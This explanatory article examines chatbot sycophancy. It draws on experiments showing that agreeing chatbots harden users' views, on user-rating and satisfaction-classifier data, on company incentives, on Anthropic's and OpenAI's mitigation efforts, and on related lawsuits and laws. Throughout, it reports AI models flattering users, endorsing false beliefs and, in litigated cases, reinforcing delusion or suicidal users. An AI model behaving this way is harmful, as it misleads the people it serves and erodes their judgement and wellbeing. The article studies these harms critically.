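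People prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, at least over one that condemns them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict, then read a reply that either took their side or didn't.

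In the third, 800 people chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a real conflict from their lives. According to an earlier version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the model to treat the person's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how answers differed between people who got the agreeing chatbot and people who got the disagreeing one. The first column of results comes from one of the two experiments with imagined conflicts.

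| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Likelihood of using the chatbot again | +13% | +13% |
| Quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in its morals | +6% | +9% |

Repairing the relationship meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. In letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disagreeing replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreeing replies. The agreeing replies mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference.

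People who thought a human wrote the advice trusted it more than people who thought an AI wrote it. But advice that agreed with them changed their view of the conflict just as much whichever source they thought it came from, and whether or not its tone was friendly.

Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral chatbot in their experiments because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. We therefore can't tell how much the agreeing chatbot hardened people's views and how much the disagreeing one softened them. Some participants in the third experiment may also have been in the right. If a chatbot persuaded them to apologise by calling their behaviour morally unacceptable, that was not a good outcome.

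The evidence on preference has the same gap. People would understandably rather return to a chatbot that defends them than to one that condemns them, and a difference of 13% seems modest. They might be just as willing to return to a chatbot that tactfully pointed out the other side of the story as to one that flatters them.

Ratings from real conversations support this. *Who's in Charge?* classified more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations that could have distorted a user's beliefs, values or actions had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. This was true across subjects, so a tendency to rate personal chats more kindly than help with code doesn't fully explain it.

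Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still gave above-average ratings. But ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values or let Claude make a value judgement for them, and many of these users expressed regret. Ratings therefore seem to reflect harm that people notice, and someone who has come to believe something false usually doesn't know it.

Anthropic's researchers also tested whether this bias reaches Claude through the preference model, the program that grades replies in training. They wrote 360 conversations that invited bad replies, such as a user asking Claude to confirm a dubious claim. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 32 replies to each, and the researchers looked at which reply the preference model scored highest in larger and larger subsets. If it had scored bad replies higher, they would have come top more often as the subsets grew, but the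 rate barely changed. So this preference model, which Anthropic had trained to reward honesty as well as helpfulness, didn't amplify users' preference for such replies, but it didn't correct for it either.

### Why satisfaction is a poor measure of wellbeing

OpenAI's satisfaction classifier rates personal conversations highest. Between May 2024 and June 2025, messages in the Self-Expression category, which includes relationships, greetings and role-play, got more than seven good ratings for every bad one. The ratio was 2.7 for Technical Help and 1.7 for images and other media.

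The classifier measures satisfaction only from the user's next message, so it misses mistakes that take longer to show. When a program crashes, the user finds out within a minute and complains in the next message, but someone who gets bad advice about her marriage may not find out for a year, and by then she may not blame the chatbot. Higher satisfaction with relationship advice therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT is better at relationships than at programming.

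People also don't type their dissatisfaction. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that disappointed them. Of the messages studied, 17.8% followed a disappointing reply. The researchers tested whether programs could identify those messages, using a score on which random guessing gets 17.8% and perfect detection gets 100%.

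The best programs scored about 33%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it was given only the user's message and 19.9% when it was also given the reply before it. The sample is small and OpenAI's classifier works differently, but a company that judges users' satisfaction from their next message probably misses much of their disappointment.

Even a perfect measure of satisfaction would describe only how people felt about the chat. Their wellbeing also depends on what happens afterwards, such as whether they make up with a brother or get some sleep. *Who's in Charge?* cites two randomised trials of people who used AI over a longer period, and neither found a discernible lasting benefit to wellbeing. According to the title of one trial, people readily follow an AI's personal advice, but it doesn't improve their wellbeing.

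Brooks's case shows how ratings can fail to identify bad responses. Adler describes how, when Brooks reported what had happened, OpenAI's support team encouraged him in one reply to press thumbs-down on responses that were "incorrect or otherwise problematic". But for three weeks Brooks had thought the responses were brilliant, so he would presumably have pressed thumbs-up if he had rated them then.

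### The dispute over motive

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt chatbots and keep using them. OpenAI earns money from ChatGPT subscriptions, and in February 2026 it also began testing advertisements in the United States. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the head of ChatGPT had set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

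OpenAI writes in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it isn't trying to hold people's attention, and that it cares more about whether they do what they came to do than about time spent or clicks. It also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which it treats as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI expects that if ChatGPT helps people, some of them will subscribe.

Counting return visits does not distinguish a man who opens ChatGPT every evening to practise Spanish from one who opens it every evening because it agrees with him about his ex-wife when nobody else does. Agreement made Cheng's participants more likely to say they would come back, so a company that aimed only for return visits, and ignored time spent, could still end up with a sycophantic chatbot.

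How a company earns money also affects whether it benefits from long conversations. A subscriber pays the same for ten minutes a day as for 14 hours, and long conversations cost OpenAI more to run. Subscriptions therefore give OpenAI a reason to keep customers but not to prolong their conversations. Advertising weakens the incentive to keep conversations short, since longer ones have room for more advertisements. OpenAI has said that it won't show advertisements near sensitive subjects such as mental health. If it keeps to that, the most emotional conversations won't earn advertising money directly, though they may still bring people back.

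The companies' best argument is that flattery makes users trust them less. The April 2025 update supports this, since OpenAI withdrew it within days. But the effect on trust seems to depend on the kind of flattery. In the research behind the Social Sycophancy Scale, readers distrusted gushing chatbots, while uncritical agreement had almost no effect on trust. Cheng's participants trusted the agreeing chatbot more. So the fear of losing trust gives companies a much stronger reason to cut compliments than to cut undeserved agreement.

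In April 2025, OpenAI wasn't measuring sycophancy before it released new versions of ChatGPT. It did measure whether users liked the new version, and it followed that measurement over its testers' judgement when the two conflicted. None of this shows that OpenAI set out to make ChatGPT flatter people, and a sycophantic version could be released again without anyone wanting one.

### Changing how the model replies

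Anthropic has published the most detailed account of an attempt to train sycophancy out of a model. It had found that conversations about relationships contained the largest number of cases of Claude flattering people, and that Claude gave in more when people pushed back. The company collected examples of how people push back, such as criticising Claude's first answer or adding a lot of one-sided detail, and invented relationship scenarios that used them. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario, and a second copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

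Anthropic tested the result by having the new models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the new models had written the earlier replies. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it has already written. In relationship conversations, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

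Halving the rate is a substantial improvement if it holds up in ordinary use. But many other things changed between the two models, and Anthropic didn't train a version without the new scenarios, so it can't say how much the scenarios contributed. The test also consists of conversations where older models failed, so a new model that failed just as often, but in different conversations, would score better on it. And since Claude graded both the training and the test, the new model may partly have learned to give answers that Claude grades highly. Anthropic also doesn't report whether Opus 4.7 contradicts more people who are right.

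OpenAI's main result is still the 42% drop in undesirable replies about emotional reliance that it reported in October 2025. In February 2026 it retired GPT-4o, which had behaved much worse than GPT-5 in long test conversations, though the retirement distressed people who were attached to the model. But newer models aren't necessarily franker. ChatGPT-5.3 had the highest rate of sycophancy of the four web apps that Klem and Peters tested in 2026.

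In October 2026 the advocacy group Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk after it failed the group's tests in five key areas, according to *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026).

Chatbots may be able to become less sycophantic without becoming cold. People often worry about coldness, which was a common complaint when GPT-5 arrived and is a real loss for those who find comfort in ChatGPT. In Cheng's experiments, the warm and neutral versions of a reply had the same effect on people's judgement, and only its content mattered. This suggests that making a chatbot less friendly does little good, and that it can disagree with users kindly, for example when telling someone that they owe their sister an apology.

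ChatGPT has also reminded people to take breaks during long sessions since August 2025, as 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published evidence on whether people follow the reminders. They pose little risk to the company's business, since someone who takes a break and comes back the next day still counts as a returning user. A gentle suggestion to rest is unlikely to be enough for someone who believes the fate of the world depends on the conversation.

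### Checking a user's history and reading flagged chats

A company could also reduce false alarms by looking for signs of trouble across a person's conversations instead of judging each one alone. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations, and someone has 20 harmless conversations a month. The chance of at least one false flag is 18%, but the chance of three or more is about 0.1%. If the classifier flags 30% of the conversations of someone who is in trouble, that person has a 96% chance of being flagged at least three times in 20 conversations.

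The real improvement would be smaller, because the classifier can make the same error about the same user repeatedly. For example, a crime novelist might set it off every day. Still, acting on repeated flags fits Nguyen and colleagues' advice that companies should step in gradually when several signs keep recurring. It might also have helped Brooks, whose transcript set off OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly. However, the company would have to keep a record of which users seem lonely, deluded or suicidal, and courts or hackers might obtain it.

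Deciding what to do after a flag is harder. Recommending a professional is the easiest response, but it does little for people who can't afford one or have learned to ignore the advice.

Human reviewers could judge each case better, but there are too many cases. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.8 million users a week may show signs of suicidal planning. Spending five minutes on each user's chats would take 150,000 hours a week, the full-time work of 3,750 people, not counting false alarms. The team that Pulitzer Center describes is tiny and already can't keep up.

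Leaked documents that Cox describes show that part of the job of the contractors who rate ChatGPT's replies is to make it less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human. This is a sensible way to counter users' own ratings, because a contractor has no stake in a user's quarrel and is less likely to enjoy reading that the user is right.

Human review means that strangers read private conversations. OpenAI tries to remove personal information first but admits that some sensitive details get through. One person who works with the chats doubted that users know this happens. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review. Users who found out that people read their chats might well stop confiding in chatbots, including about things they need help with.

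### Lawsuits and laws

Several lawsuits claim that GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' suicides. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam, and seven more suits followed in November. OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam's death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

Like researchers, the families face the problem of showing what would have happened without the chatbot. But a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and researchers can't. If a case depends on whether OpenAI knew about the risk, the company's admission that it released the April 2025 update despite testers' doubts could matter.

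In December 2025, the attorneys general of dozens of US states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They warned that such outputs might break existing state laws, which they can enforce by suing. They also asked for safety tests before release, independent audits and a way to notify users exposed to harmful replies, though the letter doesn't legally require these measures.

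The laws already in force mostly cover safety procedures and reminders rather than the incentives that shape chatbot behaviour. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, and California requires such reminders for users known to be minors, along with suggestions to take a break. Californians harmed by a violation can sue. An early draft of the California bill would have restricted features that encourage excessive use, but legislators dropped that part.

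Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned manipulative techniques that cause significant harm. It is unclear whether the ban covers a chatbot that has merely learned to agree with people.

Procedures for suicidal users may well save lives. The reminders are less promising against sycophancy, because Cheng's participants were swayed just as much when they knew the advice came from an AI. Cheng and colleagues instead want regulators to require audits of a model's behaviour before release. An audit could check, for example, how often a new version sides with people who are clearly in the wrong. After April 2025, OpenAI promised to run its own tests for sycophancy, but neither state's law requires it to run them or publish the results.
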